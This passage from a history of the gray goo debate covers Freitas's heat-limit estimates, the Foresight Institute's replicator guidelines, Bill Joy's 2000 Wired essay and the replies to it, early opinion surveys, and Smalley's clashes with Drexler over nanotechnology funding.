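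Heat is a tighter limit. Building replicators releases energy, and the Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. The time needed is roughly

t = E ÷ (P_out − P_sun)

where E is the heat released, P_out is the power the Earth radiates and P_sun is the power it absorbs from sunlight. P_out rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a hotter planet sheds heat much faster.

Freitas assumed that the replicators would release 100 megajoules per kilogram, or 5 × 10²³ joules for the whole biosphere. If the Earth warmed by 4°C, which he thought climate scientists would notice at once, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it absorbed. At that rate, consuming the biosphere would take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 20 months.

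On these assumptions, Drexler's "matter of days" looks wrong, at least for converting the whole biosphere. Converting it in five days would heat the Earth's surface to about 190°C, which would boil off the water, char much of the replicators' food and kill everything living there. A malicious designer might also want to kill organisms without converting them, which Freitas treated as a more difficult case.

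The 20-month estimate depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Plants and other photosynthetic organisms use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and at that efficiency the time falls to about seven months. Drexler had calculated in *Nanosystems* that almost perfectly efficient chemistry might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would cut the time to about 14 hours for the same warming. Freitas replied that nobody knew how to design anything so efficient, and that a machine able to digest every kind of organism would probably be wasteful. That is a reasonable guess about early machines, but no physical law requires such waste.

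Heat also does little to slow the early stages. In one of Freitas's examples, the average temperature settles at 27°C. The replicators grow freely until they weigh 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 percent of all living matter. Heat then stretches the remaining 17 doublings over about seven months. Almost all the time available for a response therefore comes after the replicators have reached 50 million tonnes.

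Freitas's airborne case, "gray dust", leaves far less time. These replicators would take carbon from the air and energy from sunlight, and copy themselves in about 46 minutes. After 1.85 days they would block 1 percent of sunlight, enough for existing instruments to detect. About three and a half hours later they would block nearly all of it. Growth would then stop being exponential because the machines would shade one another, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

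Freitas proposed straining the dust out of the air with nets carried by defensive nanorobots that could not copy themselves. An 88 kg load launched from each of a million sites could sweep the atmosphere in about a day. He also thought that better dust monitors might detect the threat much earlier. But the nanorobots would have to be ready beforehand, and both they and the dust are hypothetical. His conclusion that all his scenarios "appear to permit early detection" is fair if somebody is monitoring, but detection only helps if there is also a working defence.

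He therefore recommended using infrared satellites to look for unexplained hot spots, researching defences, and immediately imposing an international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves. The moratorium would have exempted computer simulations.

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often lacked them, but had "a number of concerns". Another member of the mailing list replied to Finney that gray goo would come late in any arms race, after diamondoid fighter jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons. Freitas could therefore be right in every detail, the member argued, without showing that there was a safe path to nanotechnology.

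Freitas assumed that someone could build a replicator of a certain size, speed and efficiency, and calculated what would happen if they did. His figures are therefore not evidence that such a replicator is possible. The chemistry Drexler and Smalley disputed is still the main obstacle to building one.

### Factories that cannot escape

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal Nanotechnology. They argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) explains that Drexler started from a biological model in 1981, which led him to focus on self-replication, but had moved to a factory model by the time of *Nanosystems*.

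The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, lists five things a free-living replicator must contain: a means of moving about, a protective shell, a full set of instructions with a computer to read them, a way to turn random chemicals into feedstock, and a way to turn feedstock into more machines. The small machines in a molecular factory need only the last of these. The factory can stay in one place, run on purified chemicals and take instructions from an outside computer, and an arm removed from it would be inert.

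Such a factory could still make another factory, and the two could make two more, so production would double just as it does in chapter 4 of *Engines*. Rincon (2004), in *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*, reports that Phoenix and Drexler called this "autoproduction" to distinguish it from self-replication. The distinction is useful because the growth would stop if people stopped supplying chemicals and instructions.

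The argument gives good reason to doubt that gray goo could arise by accident. A factory designer would have no reason to add a digestive system and a means of escape, and it is hard to see how either could appear by mistake. In *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), an Institute of Physics press release, Phoenix says a runaway replicator would require "a deliberate and difficult engineering process". Someone might still attempt it. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that a machine can be undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary but still possible to build. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that physical law did not rule out a runaway replicator, and wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. They were more worried that factories could make ordinary, non-replicating weapons in huge quantities and start an arms race.

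In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks. But he wished he had chosen a name "less appealingly alliterative" than "gray goo". He thought a label such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He also wished he had started describing desktop factories sooner, so that people would picture a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet instead of swarms of nanobugs.

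Drexler blamed the gray goo scare for distracting people from more serious dangers and for leading scientists who wanted to calm the public to deny that molecular manufacturing was possible. He had a point about the distraction, but his own book had presented self-copying assemblers as the normal way to make things, so readers who connected molecular manufacturing with replicators had understood the book correctly.

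### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute had meanwhile turned many of Drexler's safeguards into written guidelines, which began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 and went through several public versions from 2000. The early text, reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, says that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It suggests making them depend on artificial "vitamins" or on instructions broadcast from outside, and giving them expiry dates. It also calls for encrypting a replicator's instructions so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint. A mutation would then produce a machine that could not copy itself, instead of a slightly different one that might spread.

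In 2004 the Foresight Institute rewrote the guidelines as scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate themselves from 0 to 5. By then the preferred approach was to avoid self-replicating machines in manufacturing altogether. The older restrictions still applied to any replicators built under approved and controlled conditions.

The guidelines were voluntary. Zyvex was the first company to support them, while Dyson thought they might be "a bit too cautious". Jacobstein acknowledged that a sophisticated and determined opponent could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. But he doubted that a general ban would work, because even a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave development to the few who ignored it. He favoured combining specific controls with monitoring and defences, an approach similar to Drexler's active shields.

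In 2003, supporters of the guidelines helped draft an amendment to a nanotechnology bill in the House of Representatives. The amendment called for a safety study covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature and defences against them. The final law omitted this study and called only for one on "molecular self-assembly", which led to the National Research Council's 2006 review.

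## Bill Joy's Wired essay and the spread of the fear

Omni, a magazine that mixed popular science with science fiction, wrote about gray goo in November 1986, so the idea first reached people who already enjoyed speculating about the future. It reached a much wider public in the spring of 2000, when Wired ran a cover story by Bill Joy. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had led the design of Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology.

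### How Joy changed his mind

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls reading *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and feeling "a sense of calm". If nanotechnology was going to solve so many problems, he felt less pressure to solve them himself. He used to ask people, as homework, to design a vampire using nanotechnology and, for extra credit, an antidote. At Foresight's 1989 conference he told the audience that scientists could not just do their science and ignore the ethics. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he moved to Colorado to develop software for the Internet.

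In the autumn of 1998 Joy met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether people would ever turn into robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy was most troubled by a passage it quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which predicted that people would come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy also read *Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to displace humans much as North American mammals had displaced South America's marsupials.

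In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit components, had become practical. Joy concluded that computers could keep improving for another 30 years, and that by 2030 they would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to make the machines Kurzweil and Moravec described possible. He also reread *Engines* and decided that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

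Hasslacher's news was much better evidence for faster computers than for assemblers, because a molecule can carry a current in a circuit built without an assembler. Joy linked the two mostly because he expected molecular electronics to become lucrative and attract investment to all of nanotechnology. He credited Mark Reed, an electrical engineer at Yale, with teaching him about the field. But in MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999), Reed said there had been "no experimental verification for any of Drexler's ideas". No one had built an assembler by 2020, when Joy's 20-year timeline ended.

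### The case for relinquishment

Joy's argument starts with self-replication. Engineered organisms, robots and nanobots could all make copies of themselves, while "a bomb is blown up only once". He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying can disable a machine or bring down a service. He thought such copying could do substantial physical damage outside computers.

He then compared these technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large programmes. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require none of these, so a small group could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, which made it hard to imagine confining the work to national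 laboratories.

Someone might use genetic engineering to create a plague like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a bereaved biologist releases a disease that kills selectively. Intelligent robots might build improved copies of themselves and become a species that replaces humans. Nanotechnology might produce gray goo, or weapons that attack only a certain region or only people with certain genes.

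Joy did not expect scientists to stop on their own. Physicists had begun work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first, but they kept working after Germany surrendered. Joy thought momentum was the most likely reason, since the first test was so close.

Joy considered two ways to avoid the dangers and rejected both. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. Drexler's active shield might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, and Joy thought that shields against dangerous robots or engineered organisms would be no safer. The remaining option was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

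Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned into an international commitment. To verify relinquishment, he wanted inspections online and at physical sites, new protection for companies' secrets, and a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath for scientists.

The precedent is weaker than Joy suggests. The convention bans weapons but leaves biologists free to study the same microbes for medical purposes, whereas Joy wanted to limit the knowledge itself. The Soviet Union also signed the convention and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years. Joy admitted that inspection becomes harder when forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and that his three technologies did not divide neatly into civilian and military uses. If, as he assumed, a small group needs no large facility or rare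 material, inspectors also have very little to look for.

### Joy's gray goo and Drexler's

Joy quotes the gray goo passage from *Engines* almost in full and adds that this ending to human history "could stem from a simple laboratory accident". Drexler had thought people could contain accidents and had worried more about deliberate abuse. Joy calls some of Drexler's safeguards naive, but he discusses only the shield.

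Joy also does not explain how an accident could produce a machine able to find food and copy itself outdoors. His footnote to the sentence about a laboratory accident refers to Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which an unusual form of ice freezes the oceans. Phoenix and Drexler's later argument that a runaway replicator would take deliberate engineering is much better supported. But anyone who first read about gray goo in *Wired* would have learned about the accident and few of the precautions.

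The two men also drew opposite conclusions about research. In an open letter to Smalley that the Foresight Institute published in 2003, Drexler wrote that he had argued from the beginning for vigorous research by the United States and its allies, because others might abuse the technology.

### The replies

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to Joy's remedy. He argued that no one could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it resulted from a long trend towards smaller devices, which many groups were pursuing for different reasons. He also argued that banning whole fields would deprive sick people of treatments and drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with the expertise.

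Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Researchers would agree not to develop machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment, as the Foresight guidelines recommended, or replicators that carried their own instructions. This would leave most research untouched, making it far easier to accept than Joy's proposal. But a hostile designer could ignore a narrow ban as easily as a broad one, so Kurzweil also wanted defensive technology and surveillance.

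Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses. Defences had developed alongside them, so by his estimate the harm they did was less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit from computers and networks. The comparison is not very reassuring, because people can wipe an infected computer and start again. Kurzweil acknowledged that computer viruses are rarely lethal and expected a much stronger response to a lethal threat. But even that might fail if the first serious outbreak left no time to learn from mistakes.

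John Seely Brown, director of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and the social researcher Paul Duguid were more sceptical about the threat itself. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of tunnel vision. They recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home. Those forecasters had looked only at the technology and missed the protesters, regulators and treaties that later slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Opposition to genetically modified food was already having a similar effect.

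Brown and Duguid also complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. Drexler and Merkle had worked with them at Xerox and simulated molecular machines there. Brown and Duguid accepted that the simulations showed such devices were possible in theory, but pointed out that nobody had laid out a detailed route to a practical system.

That is a good objection, and the route is still missing. The argument about social forces is less convincing against Joy's worst case, because nuclear power stations and modified crops are easy to see and need customers, while Joy was worried about small groups that would need neither permission nor public support. Brown and Duguid also assured readers that computers were about as far as ever from the language skills of a five-year-old, but that is no longer true.

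Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, also replied that no organism or machine copies itself in isolation, so people can limit replication by controlling the environment it needs. They quoted Merkle's observation that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled surroundings. They warned that exaggerating a threat can do harm. Thomas Malthus's forecasts of overpopulation helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain, and fear of new technologies might make civil liberties look expendable.

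Readers of Wired were divided too, and the magazine's *Rants & Raves* (2000) printed a selection of their letters. John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation predicted that a ban would need a worldwide police state and would work about as well as the war on drugs. Freeman Dyson, who had warned about self-copying machines in 1972, now thought the real dangers came from biotechnology. He expected the essay to increase distrust between people who disagreed. Harold Kroto, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize with Smalley, wrote: "I share Bill Joy's apprehension."

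### How far the fear spread

The essay attracted attention almost at once. *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, a news story in The Register on 17 March 2000, called it a "landmark essay", although its writer doubted that a robotic world was possible in our lifetimes. In July Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, mentioned the "buzz" about it and a CNN interview with Joy. Dixon (2000) wrote in *Manifest Technology* that by October Joy was discussing the subject at least once a week in talks and follow-up articles.

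Wired's editors wrote that the New York Times and the Washington Post had recognised the essay as a landmark. They also quoted a Times of London report that people were comparing it to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Wired had an obvious interest in promoting the essay, but the letters it published show that the essay reached well beyond the computer industry. The writers included a class of 14-year-olds in Piacenza, Italy, who said they had grown anxious about new technology. Most of the letters were about robots, genetic engineering or technology in general, and very few mentioned gray goo.

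Nanotechnology did not become a regular news story either. Andrew Laing of the media analysis firm Cormex Research studied leading American and Canadian newspapers in 2004. *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* (2005) reports that each outlet published on average slightly more than one substantial item a month on the subject. A separate study of metaphors in the American popular press from the 1980s to the early 2000s found that positive or harmless images far outnumbered frightening ones such as gray goo.

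Early opinion surveys found little public alarm:

- The sociologist William Bainbridge published an internet survey of 3,909 people in 2002. More than 57 percent agreed that humans would benefit greatly from nanotechnology. Only 9 percent agreed with a sentence from the top of Joy's essay, which said that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species".
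- In the autumn of 2002 the Eurobarometer survey interviewed about 15,000 people across the European Union. Some 29 percent thought nanotechnology would improve life and 6 percent expected it to make life worse, while 53 percent did not know. In a companion telephone survey in the United States, the figures were 50, 4 and 35 percent.
- Michael Cobb and colleagues at North Carolina State University surveyed 1,536 Americans by telephone for a study published in 2004. Respondents were more hopeful than worried, and the risk they most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. According to the Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology*, 57 percent chose medical advances as the most important benefit.

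Bainbridge's respondents volunteered online, so they probably liked technology more than most people did. The other two surveys used random samples and also found few pessimists. None of the three surveys can show whether Joy changed anyone's mind, because nobody had asked comparable questions before April 2000. The many "don't know" answers suggest that opinion could still have changed a lot.

The fear may have mattered more among people who wrote about science. Julia Moore, an adviser at the US National Science Foundation, told a government meeting about a call from a newspaper journalist who was preparing an article on nanotechnology (Moore 2003, *New Technologies*). The journalist had read Joy's essay and a New York Times story about the "great Gray Goo debate", and had seen British headlines about Prince Charles and "grey goo". This is only one journalist, but it shows how an essay that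 most of the public had never read could influence what they read later.

Smalley gave another example in his last letter to Drexler in 2003. He had read 30 essays by Texas school students, and nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. Most of the students were deeply worried about them. The essays were the best entries in a contest, so they are weak evidence about teenagers in general, but they clearly affected Smalley, who told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children".

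### Smalley and the National Nanotechnology Initiative

Smalley also had a research programme to defend. In January 2000, about two months before Joy's essay, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a plan to expand and coordinate federal research at the nanometre scale. Lane and Kalil, two of its main advocates in the White House, write that Clinton's budget would have raised annual spending from $270 million to $495 million. In February the administration sent Congress a detailed plan, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), in which it promised "the Next Industrial Revolution".

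Smalley directed a $33 million nanotechnology centre at Rice and was one of the field's best-known spokesmen. He and three other scientists briefed senators in early April, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Senate Science and Technology Caucus Holds Briefing on Nanotechnology* (AIP, 2000). Congress had still not approved the initiative in October, when Washington Monthly (2000) expected it to pass "in some form this fall".

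Smalley had already complained about fat and sticky fingers in 1997. In November 1998, more than a year before Joy's essay, he gave MIT Technology Review essentially the same objection about controlling neighbouring atoms that he published in 2001. The timing of the 2001 version is therefore weak evidence that he attacked assemblers to protect the money.

Smalley did not always sound equally certain about this. When a radio interviewer asked him in August 2000 about nanotechnology getting out of control, he called self-replicating robots "a silly concern" but qualified this with "at the moment", according to the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley comments on runaway replicators*. He expected people to have time to notice dangers and deal with them, as they had with genetic engineering.

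Smalley's later statements were more categorical. The Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* reproduces a statement he wrote in 2000 for a federal report on the social implications of nanotechnology. In it he called nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy", urged people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from the field, and wrote that the initiative should go forward. He also praised technology that would build "one atom at a time", though in "Nature's way", by which he presumably meant chemistry without robot arms.

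Smalley did not mention Joy in either the interview or the statement. The clearest link is in C&EN's introduction to his 2003 exchange with Drexler, where the editors reported that Smalley believed speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for it. The editors gave Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* as examples. The Foresight Institute claimed that Smalley had tried to dismiss Joy's concerns because he feared for government funding. But the Institute was on Drexler's side, so its account of Smalley's motives deserves less weight than his own words.

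Those words show that he wanted to protect public support for nanotechnology, but the interviews from 1997 and 1998 are strong evidence that he didn't invent a chemical objection for that purpose. The alarm may have encouraged him to turn a doubt into a flat "never", but he could also have become more convinced by thinking further about the chemistry. His motive doesn't affect whether the objection was correct.

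By September 2001 Smalley was arguing in Scientific American that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Drexler later complained that Smalley's words had been "remarkably effective in changing how this issue is perceived". Smalley had worried about funding, but in December 2003, the month their final exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years.
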